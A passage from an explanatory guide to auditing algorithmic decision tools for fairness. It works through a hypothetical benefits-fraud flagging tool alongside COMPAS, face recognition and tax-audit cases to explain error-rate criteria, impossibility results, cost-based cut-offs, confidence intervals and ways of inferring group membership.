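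pymetrics typically sorted applicants into three tiers, with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and let clients change them. Wilson and colleagues found that the model they examined most closely satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. Bommasani and colleagues used a single cut-off and counted every recommended applicant as selected. If a recruiter contacted only the top tier, the gap that applicants experienced could have been wider than the one in the study. The institute should likewise calculate the benefits tool's impact ratio at 70, at 80 and at any other cut-off the city is considering.

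### What outcome measures leave out

None of these measures accounts for who was qualified. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom can do the job well. An employer selects the 50 qualified applicants from one group and 50 applicants at random from the other. The impact ratio is 1.0, but a qualified applicant in the second group was only half as likely to be selected as one in the first.

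A gap in selection rates may also reflect a real difference in relevant qualifications. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the models picked good employees, so they could not determine whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well.

Comparing groups job by job also misses what happens to one person across many applications. pymetrics let people play its games only once every 330 days, so different models scored the same performance. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected every time.

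Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. As evidence, they cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers who decided independently would tend to reject the same weaker candidates. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor.

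In the benefits example, the institute can account for who deserved a flag because it knows from the separate team's check that the base rates of overstated claims are 9% in group A and 14% in group B. A tool that flagged exactly those claims would leave 91% of group A and 86% of group B unflagged, an impact ratio of about 0.95. The actual ratio is 0.75, so the difference in base rates explains only a small part of the gap, and the institute has to look for the rest in the tool's mistakes.

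## How are differences in error rates measured, and can they all be removed?

The separate team's check of all 10,000 files lets the institute count the benefits tool's mistakes in each group. Suppose its 600 right flags and 1,800 wrong ones divide like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct claims** | 7,280 | 1,720 |
| **Correct claims flagged** | 1,200 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | 16.5% | 34.9% |
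| **Overstated claims** | 720 | 280 |
| **Overstated claims missed** | 320 | 80 |
| **False negative rate** | 44.4% | 28.6% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 25% | 25% |

Honest applicants in group B are about twice as likely as those in group A to wait six weeks for their money. But one flag in four is correct in both groups, so the vendor can reply that a flag is equally reliable in both. Both statements are true, and the disagreement is over which rates should be equal. When base rates differ between groups, a tool can rarely equalise all these rates.

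### Equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined two of the standard criteria. A tool satisfies equalised odds if its false positive rate and false negative rate are each the same in every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that covers only the people who deserve the favourable outcome. In lending, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

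In the benefits example, the deserving applicants are those whose claims are correct, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues define it as equal true positive rates because in their loan example a positive is someone who repays. An auditor who copies their formula without checking what counts as positive could compare the wrong errors.

Hardt and colleagues prefer these criteria to equal selection rates, which would rule out even a perfect tool whenever base rates differ. They also argue that equalised odds puts the burden of poor predictions on the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data on the groups the tool predicts badly. An outside auditor can check the criteria without seeing the code, since the calculation needs only each person's group, the tool's output and the true outcome. But these three facts do not reveal causes, and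 Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical figures even if most people would consider one fair and the other unfair.

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the predicted outcome, regardless of group. If a score of 75 meant a 30% chance of an overstated claim in group A and 15% in group B, caseworkers would have a reason to interpret it differently for each group. A related criterion, predictive parity, requires equal positive predictive values at the cut-off. A calibrated score can fail this criterion because one group's flagged applicants may cluster just above the cut-off and the other's far above it.

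False positive rates reflect the harm to people who are wrongly flagged. When a flag brings help, as in disease screening, false negative rates matter most to the people affected. Calibration and predictive parity mainly protect the people who act on the output from misinterpreting it.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and many American judges see the score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. They counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

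| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **No new arrest, but rated higher risk** | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| **New arrest, but rated low risk** | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| **Rated higher risk, with a new arrest** | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| **Rated low risk, with a new arrest** | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that fairness depended on what a rating predicts, which the last two rows show. According to ProPublica, an earlier Northpointe study had found that the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 69% of the time for white defendants and 67% for Black defendants.

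ProPublica's counts support Northpointe fairly well in the third row, where the four-point gap is at the edge of statistical significance, but less well in the fourth, where the z-score is 3.7. These two rows are also less reliable than the others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorted the predictive values. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

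Some critics objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap in error rates remained when only scores above 7 counted as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

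### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova also showed that Northpointe's criterion and ProPublica's could not both hold in Broward County, where 51% of the Black defendants in the data and 39% of the white defendants had a new arrest. The reason is an identity that connects the base rate (p) with the three other rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The identity follows from counting flags. Among N applicants, pN have overstated their claims, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N applicants with correct claims gives the false positive rate.

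Suppose the benefits tool scores 1,000 applicants in each of two other groups, C and D, with the same positive predictive value (80%) and the same false negative rate (20%):

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 50% | 20% |
| **Overstated claims** | 500 | 200 |
| **Overstated claims flagged** | 400 | 160 |
| **All flags** | 500 | 200 |
| **Wrong flags** | 100 | 40 |
| **Correct claims** | 500 | 800 |
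| **False positive rate** | 20% | 5% |

The identity gives the same answers, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group C and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group D. An honest applicant in group C is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group D, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of overstated claims in each.

Equalising the false positive rates requires giving up one of the other equalities. If the positive predictive value stays at 80%, lowering group C's false positive rate to 5% raises its false negative rate to 80%, so the tool would find only 100 of the 500 overstated claims. Chouldechova calculates that the same approach would raise COMPAS's false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

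The alternative is to let the positive predictive values differ, which Chouldechova considers preferable in at least some cases. If the vendor improved the tool so that group C's false positive rate fell to 5%, while it still missed 20% of overstated claims, the positive predictive value for that group would be 94%. Making the tool worse for group D would be far easier. Wrongly flagging another 120 of that group's honest applicants would bring both false positive rates to 20% and satisfy equalised odds, without helping anyone. An auditor should therefore report each group's rates as well as the gap between them.

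Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores expressed as probabilities. Three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 30% turn out to be positive. The second is that people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are truly negative do too.

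Smola and Smola (2026) give a short proof in *The Pokémon Theorem*. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, p. That average is also px + (1 − p)y, where x is the average score of the positives and y is the average score of the negatives. If x and y are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(x − y), so either the base rates are equal or x − y = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, x − y = 1 only if every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

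The argument applies however the scores were produced, so it also covers a judge's estimates. A tool that met all three conditions might still be unfair. Smola and Smola prove that a tool can pass any finite list of such tests and still show a difference between the groups on another.

The conflict matters more when the base rates are further apart. Here they are 9% in group A and 14% in group B. If the benefits tool had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, it would still make 2,400 flags, 600 of them correct. The positive predictive values would be 23% for group A and 33% for group B, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.97. Such a tool is mathematically possible, though the vendor might not be able to build it. The city might well accept a ten-point difference in predictive value in exchange for equal error rates.

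Other work also suggests that approximate equality is often achievable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers who tolerated small disparities found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting criteria. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, a score can be calibrated while the yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the smaller the tolerated disparities are, the closer the case must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

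### The threshold critique

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, because the groups contain different mixtures of high-risk and low-risk people.

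Suppose each applicant has either a 60% or a 10% risk of having overstated a claim, and the city knows each applicant's risk and investigates everyone above 50%. In the north of the city, 500 of 1,000 applicants have the higher risk, compared with 100 of 1,000 in the south. The city investigates 500 northerners, including 200 of the 650 whose claims are correct. It investigates 100 southerners, including 40 of the 850 whose claims are correct. The false positive rates are 31% in the north and 5% in the south, even though the city treats people with the same risk identically.

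Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination occurs at the margin, when someone from one group has to be riskier than someone from another before the city investigates. But error rates average over everyone on one side of the cut-off, including people far from it.

They also estimated the effects of equalising false positive rates in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants in the data had a new arrest for a violent offence. If judges thought it right to detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 31%. (One sentence of the paper swaps these two thresholds, but the argument works only with them as given here.) Some white defendants would then be in jail while riskier Black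 defendants went free. If violence mostly harms people in the offender's own community, the harm from these releases would fall mainly on Black neighbourhoods.

False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made their risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by giving groups of high-risk and low-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than chance. Arresting more low-risk people for minor drug offences would have a similar effect, because courts would release most of them and each release of someone who doesn't reoffend lowers the rate.

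The critique argues persuasively against inferring discrimination directly from an error-rate gap, but it depends on accurate risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that calibration does not guarantee these. For example, a bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still refuse creditworthy Black applicants because they lived in poorer areas. COMPAS was miscalibrated by sex: fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

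In the benefits example, the institute can compare the two groups' applications at the margin, where scores are just above 70. If a much smaller share of flags in that range is correct for group B than for group A, the tool is overstating group B's risk, and the city is in effect holding group B to a stricter standard. If the shares are similar, the institute still has to check whether the vendor left out information that would have cleared honest applicants in group B.

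### Base rates and past injustice

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, rejects the assumption that fairness can be judged at the moment of decision. A college that admits everyone by the same test score treats similar applicants the same way, but it reproduces the inequality between their schools. Green proposes reforms to reduce both the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people who do badly in it.

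Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending, but reply that it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for describing those differences accurately. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because theirs is about whether an estimate is correct and the other is about what a government should do with it. Irregular work accounts for part of group B's higher base rate, so a simpler way to report a change of income would lower that rate. Part-payment during an investigation would make a wrong flag less harmful. Neither reform requires deciding which error rate to equalise.

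*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise recommends addressing the social causes of unequal base rates. Adjusting the dataset is not a substitute for doing so. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study that resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

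The recorded base rates may also be wrong, because COMPAS data record arrests and the police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 30% of each of two groups reoffended, but the police caught 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 18% and 12%. The data would show a difference in conduct where none existed, and some of the "false positives" would be people who had reoffended without being caught. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses the COMPAS data but warns that they contain no reliable record of the truth. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that predicting violent offences reduces this problem, since researchers believe that arrests for violence are less biased.

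### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

An error rate can't reveal a bad label if the auditor calculates the rate from that label. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs even where it predicted their costs well.

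An audit that measures a model's errors against cost could miss disparities in how well the model identifies ill patients. Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, and 200 in each group are seriously ill. In the first group, 160 of the ill patients receive expensive treatment. In the second, where people have more trouble getting appointments, only 80 do. A model that perfectly predicts high costs selects those 160 and 80 patients. It makes no errors in either group when measured against cost, and so satisfies calibration and equalised odds on that measure, but it misses 20% of the ill patients in the first group and 60% in the second.

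*Fairness accuracy tradeoff myth* concludes that a model's accuracy is always relative to the outcome someone chose for it to predict. An auditor can test that choice by comparing patients from different groups who have the same score on a second outcome closer to what the deployer cares about, such as their number of chronic illnesses.

### Choosing a measure from the cost of each error

An auditor can't demand equality in every rate, so the choice of measure should depend on what each error does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a score that a doctor reads before deciding, it recommends calibration. In the benefits example, wrong flags are the most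 harmful error for applicants, so the institute should report the false positive rates of 16.5% and 34.9% most prominently. It should still publish the other rates, because a single figure would not show which errors might increase if it tried to close the gap.

The costs also determine where the cut-off should be. In a simplified version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's formula, flagging someone is worthwhile if the person's risk is at least

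t = c / (c + b)

where c is the harm of a wrong flag and b is the net benefit of a right one. If a right flag does three times as much good as a wrong flag does harm, t is 25%.

The tool's positive predictive value is exactly 25%, so at these costs its flags would just break even overall. That average includes the flags added when the city lowered the cut-off from 80. The tool flagged 700 applications at 80, and the lower cut-off added 1,700 more. If 300 of the original flags were right, only 300 of the added ones were, or 18%. That is below the 25% needed to break even, so lowering the cut-off did more harm than good.

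People can disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk. If only those two errors counted, a ratio of 2.6 would put the cut-off at a 28% risk, and a ratio of 15 at 6%. A city that counts only its own money will also set a different cut-off from one that counts evictions. The auditor should ask the deployer and affected people what ratio they would use, and report how the result changes between the two.

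### Confidence intervals for small groups

Error rates need more data than selection rates, because each one uses only part of a group. A simple 95% confidence interval for a rate r is

r ± 1.96 × √[ r(1 − r)/n ]

where n is the number of people in the denominator of that rate, which may be much smaller than the group. When n is below about 30, or the rate is close to 0 or 1, a method called the Wilson interval is more reliable.

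Most auditors could not have 10,000 files checked. Suppose the separate team had checked a random sample of 500, with 400 from group A and 100 from group B, and that the sample happened to match the full results as closely as possible. The Wilson intervals would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | 60 of 364: 16% (13% to 21%) | 30 of 86: 35% (26% to 45%) |
| **False negatives** | 16 of 36: 44% (30% to 60%) | 4 of 14: 29% (12% to 55%) |

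The sample would be enough to establish that the tool wrongly flags group B more often. It would provide almost no evidence about whether the tool misses more overstated claims in one group, because it contains only 14 overstated claims from group B. To estimate group B's false negative rate to within about ten percentage points, the institute would need around 80 such claims, which means checking about 560 of the group's files. It can do this by sampling more files from group B, the smaller group.

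Chouldechova's study has the same limitation. It compared the sentences that Black and white defendants would receive under a hypothetical policy based on COMPAS scores. The differences were statistically significant at every level of seriousness except the highest, where there were too few defendants to tell.

These intervals account only for chance variation in the sample. Retraining a model on slightly different data can also change its error rates. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had very different error rates for the same group. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. A vendor that retrains its model therefore needs a new test.

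### Error rates in face recognition

Face recognition is easier to audit in one respect, because testers can know for certain whether two photographs show the same person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an early and influential audit, found that commercial programs had difficulty classifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because the datasets used to develop such programs contained few dark-skinned faces. Classifying someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, but tests reported in 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms also varied between demographic groups.

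NIST still tests algorithms that companies submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which last updated its results tables in March 2025, defines a false positive as linking photographs of two different people, and a false negative as failing to link two photographs of the same person. To measure false positives, NIST compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes the test demanding because such people are more likely to resemble each other. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false positive, then calculates the rate for each group and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates.

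False negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph, and can increase when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height. False positives differ between groups even when the images are excellent, sometimes because the training data included too few people from one group. A police force could reduce the gap in false negatives with better cameras, but it would probably need a different algorithm, or at least a higher threshold, to reduce the gap in false positives.

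Some of the widest recent gaps come from Britain, where the National Physical Laboratory tested the face search in the Police National Database for the Home Office. Police use it to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would produce false matches for 4 people if all were white, 400 if all were Asian and 550 if all were Black. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that these rates applied at a lower setting of the tool, and that the number of false positives was particularly high for Black women.

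The threshold critique offers little defence here, since the groups' similarity scores differ because of how the algorithm processes faces, not because of anything the people did. The setting still mattered. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The forces were weighing lost leads against false matches, and most of the people at risk of a false match were Black or Asian. The data protection regulator, the ICO, was not consulted about that balance. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before.

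False matches can lead to arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

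The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the test, because a small test can miss a real difference. If the false positive rate were 0.04% for one group and 0.08% for another, a test would need about 59,000 searches per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if a test of 1,000 searches per group produced no false positives, the upper confidence limit for each group's rate would be 0.3%, more than seven times the old system's rate for white people.

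## What can an auditor conclude when data or access are missing?

In the benefits example so far, the institute has known every applicant's group, had all 10,000 claims checked and received the city's cooperation. Few auditors have all three. An audit with missing information can still be useful, but the auditor has to work out which conclusions the remaining evidence supports.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

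Deployers often don't know the race or ethnicity of the people they assess, sometimes because the law stops them from asking. American credit card and car loan companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but they may only invite applicants to state their race (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Many people don't answer such questions. For example, pymetrics had no race on record for about 60% of its applicants.

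An auditor can survey a random sample instead. If the institute asked 500 applicants for their ethnicity and all of them replied, it could estimate the 20-point gap in flag rates to within about ten points. But people whom the tool flagged may not want to answer more questions. Suppose only half the flagged applicants in each group reply, while everyone else does. The flag rates among those who reply will be 11% for group A and 25% for group B, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. The institute can correct this by counting each flagged respondent twice, because the city's records show whom the tool flagged. The correction works only if the flagged people who reply have the same ethnic mix as those who do not.

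A national statistics office may already hold the missing data. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple algorithm to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Statistics Netherlands gave the auditors totals for students' countries of birth and origin. It rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten, so the auditors never saw any individual's background.

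Earlier investigations of DUO had relied on surnames. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the official figures showed that inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when the risk of fraud was low. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

Holstege and colleagues also tried a method for auditors who have no data on ethnicity. Their software sorts people into clusters that differ as much as possible in how often the algorithm rates them high risk. In one cluster, the algorithm rated 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. However, the software formed the clusters from the same three characteristics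 that determined the scores, so some clusters were bound to have high scores. The link to ethnicity came from the official statistics. Without them, clustering can suggest which people to look at more closely, but can't establish which protected group is affected.

### Inferring group membership from names and addresses

Auditors in the United States often infer race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines how common a surname is in each group with how many members of each group live in an area. For two groups, the probability that someone belongs to group B is:

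P(B | name, area) = P(B) × P(name | B) × P(area | B) / [the same product for A + the same product for B]

Suppose that group B makes up 20% of applicants and group A makes up the other 80%. A certain surname belongs to 8 in 1,000 members of group B and 1 in 1,000 members of group A, and 10% of group B and 5% of group A live in a certain district. Multiplying these figures gives 0.2 × 0.008 × 0.10 = 0.00016 for group B and 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00004 for group A. An applicant with that surname in that district therefore has a 0.00016 / (0.00016 + 0.00004) = 80% chance of belonging to group B.

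Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that this assumption can fail for broad categories. For example, "Asian" includes people of Indian and Korean descent, who tend to have different surnames and live in different places. The US census also lists only surnames that at least 100 people share, which leaves out many minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Even so, McCartan and colleagues report that BISG probabilities are generally accurate.

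### How inference distorts a measured gap

Accurate probabilities of group membership can still produce a misleading estimate of the gap between groups. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities. Chen and colleagues explain how assigning everyone to their most likely group can cause this.

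In one example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who infers race from neighbourhood would count everyone in the rich one as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, and would report a gap of 100 points.

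The analyst can instead count each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities. This gives the correct answer for the bank, because approval depended only on neighbourhood. But it tends to hide discrimination between people with similar names and addresses. Suppose that 100 applicants each have an 80% chance of belonging to group B, and that 80 of them do. The tool flags 40 of these 80 (50%) and 4 of the 20 from group A (20%). The analyst, who knows only that the tool flagged 44 of the 100, estimates a flag rate of 44% for both groups and misses the 30-point gap.

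McCartan and colleagues measured this error with North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1. Their correction, which raised the estimate to 48.5, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once the analyst accounts for race, place and other recorded characteristics. That would be a poor assumption for the benefits tool, which adds points when two records spell a name differently.

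When no single estimate is trustworthy, an auditor can report a range. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) inferred race for about 148 million US tax returns from first names, surnames and addresses, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. To check the assumptions behind this range, they matched some of the returns to records of self-identified race. A more cautious method, with fewer assumptions, did not show which group the IRS audited more often.

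### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but generally not on age or sex. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, partly because deployers' own actions can cause bias. The extended exception could apply to actions like the city's decision to lower its cut-off.

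The new rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, permits processing only where it is strictly necessary, and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
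- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The article does not mention outside auditors, so it is unclear whether its condition on other parties would apply to an institute working on the city's instructions. It would be safer for the institute to write the analysis and for the city to run it on its own computers and release only group totals. The institute would then have to trust the city to run the analysis properly, or watch it do so. The regulation is already in force, but the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and essential services begin on 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

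### When only some people's true outcomes are known

A city that investigates only flagged applications never learns which of the others contained overstated claims. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whose true outcome anyone observes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give bail and credit as examples. Courts see how defendants behave on release only if they release them, and lenders see repayment only if they lend. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also found the problem in work on medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing.

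An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing the truth about people whom nobody investigated, and can also calculate the positive predictive value if the city investigates every flag. False positive and false negative rates require that missing information. DUO had reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the data that Holstege and colleagues studied, so they compared how often the algorithm rated each group high risk, but not its errors.

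Using whatever outcomes are available can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose caseworkers also investigated 200 unflagged applications because of tip-offs, and found 40 overstated claims. If the auditor applied that 20% rate to all 7,600 unflagged applications, they would estimate that the tool had missed 1,520 overstated claims, when it had missed 400.

The best remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged applications. If the institute checked 400 and found 21 overstated claims, it could estimate that the tool missed about 260 to 600 such claims overall. Since the tool caught 600, its false negative rate would be between 30% and 50%. The city should pay the sampled applicants while it checks their files, so that the audit does not delay anyone's rent.

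The IRS conducts random audits to estimate how accurate tax returns are. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of them to study claimants of a tax credit for low-paid workers. If the IRS had chosen which claimants to audit by total underpaid tax, it would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than others. It actually audited them at a higher rate, largely because it decided to pursue overclaimed credits rather than other kinds of underpayment. Ordinary audits alone could not have shown this, because they provide no data on the returns the IRS didn't select. However, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) notes that maintaining an estimate for all taxpayers, as random audits do, can conflict with catching as many errors as possible.

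**Bounds.** Without a random sample, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest error rates consistent with the evidence. Suppose the city has investigated all 2,400 flags, and the institute assumes that, in each group, unflagged claims are no more likely to be overstated than flagged ones. One flag in four is right, so at most a quarter of the unflagged claims are overstated:

| | Group A | Group B |
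|---|---|---|
| **Wrong flags** | 1,200 of 1,600 | 600 of 800 |
| **Unflagged applications** | 6,400 | 1,200 |
| **Overstated claims among them** | 0 to 1,600 | 0 to 300 |
| **False positive rate** | 16% to 20% | 33% to 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 0% to 80% | 0% to 60% |

The ranges for the false positive rate do not overlap, so the institute can conclude that the tool wrongly flags honest applicants more often in group B, even though nobody has checked any unflagged applications. It can conclude almost nothing about missed claims. The analysis assumes that the tool does at least as well as picking at random within each group. This assumption is mild, but the institute should state it in the report.

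An auditor can narrow the range of possible answers by making stronger assumptions. If the chance of an investigation depended only on recorded characteristics, the auditor could give more weight to investigated people of the kinds the city rarely investigates. An investigated person who had a one-in-four chance of being selected would count as four people. The assumption would fail if unrecorded tip-offs led to investigations, and the method can't account for people who had no chance of being investigated. Liu and colleagues also have a method that needs no assumption about who was selected. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, it can sometimes produce an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could help show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but their paper is a preliminary draft and they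 have not yet published applications to real systems.

If an office assigns files at random, an auditor can infer some missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient caseworkers. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 applications and can investigate any of them. The lenient one investigates 200 and finds 50 overstated claims, while the strict one investigates 500 and finds 80. Both sets of applications should contain about the same number of overstated claims, so the lenient caseworker probably missed at least 30 of 80, or 38%.

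The institute can test the tool in the same way. From the strict caseworker's 500 investigated files, the institute picks the 200 with the highest scores from the tool. If these contain 65 overstated claims, the tool would have found more than the lenient caseworker did with the same number of investigations. The comparison is valid only if both caseworkers are equally thorough once they open a file. It is also of little use if all caseworkers investigate the same kinds of applicants, because the outcomes for other applicants then remain unknown.

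### What different kinds of access can answer

An auditor may have complete data on outcomes and still not be allowed to see how the system works. The questions an auditor can answer depend on the kind of access:

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside testing** | Whether changing one detail of an application changes the result | How often this affects real applicants |
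| **Records of inputs and outputs** | Whether selection rates differ between groups, and error rates too if the true outcomes are available | Why they differ, and whether another design would do better |
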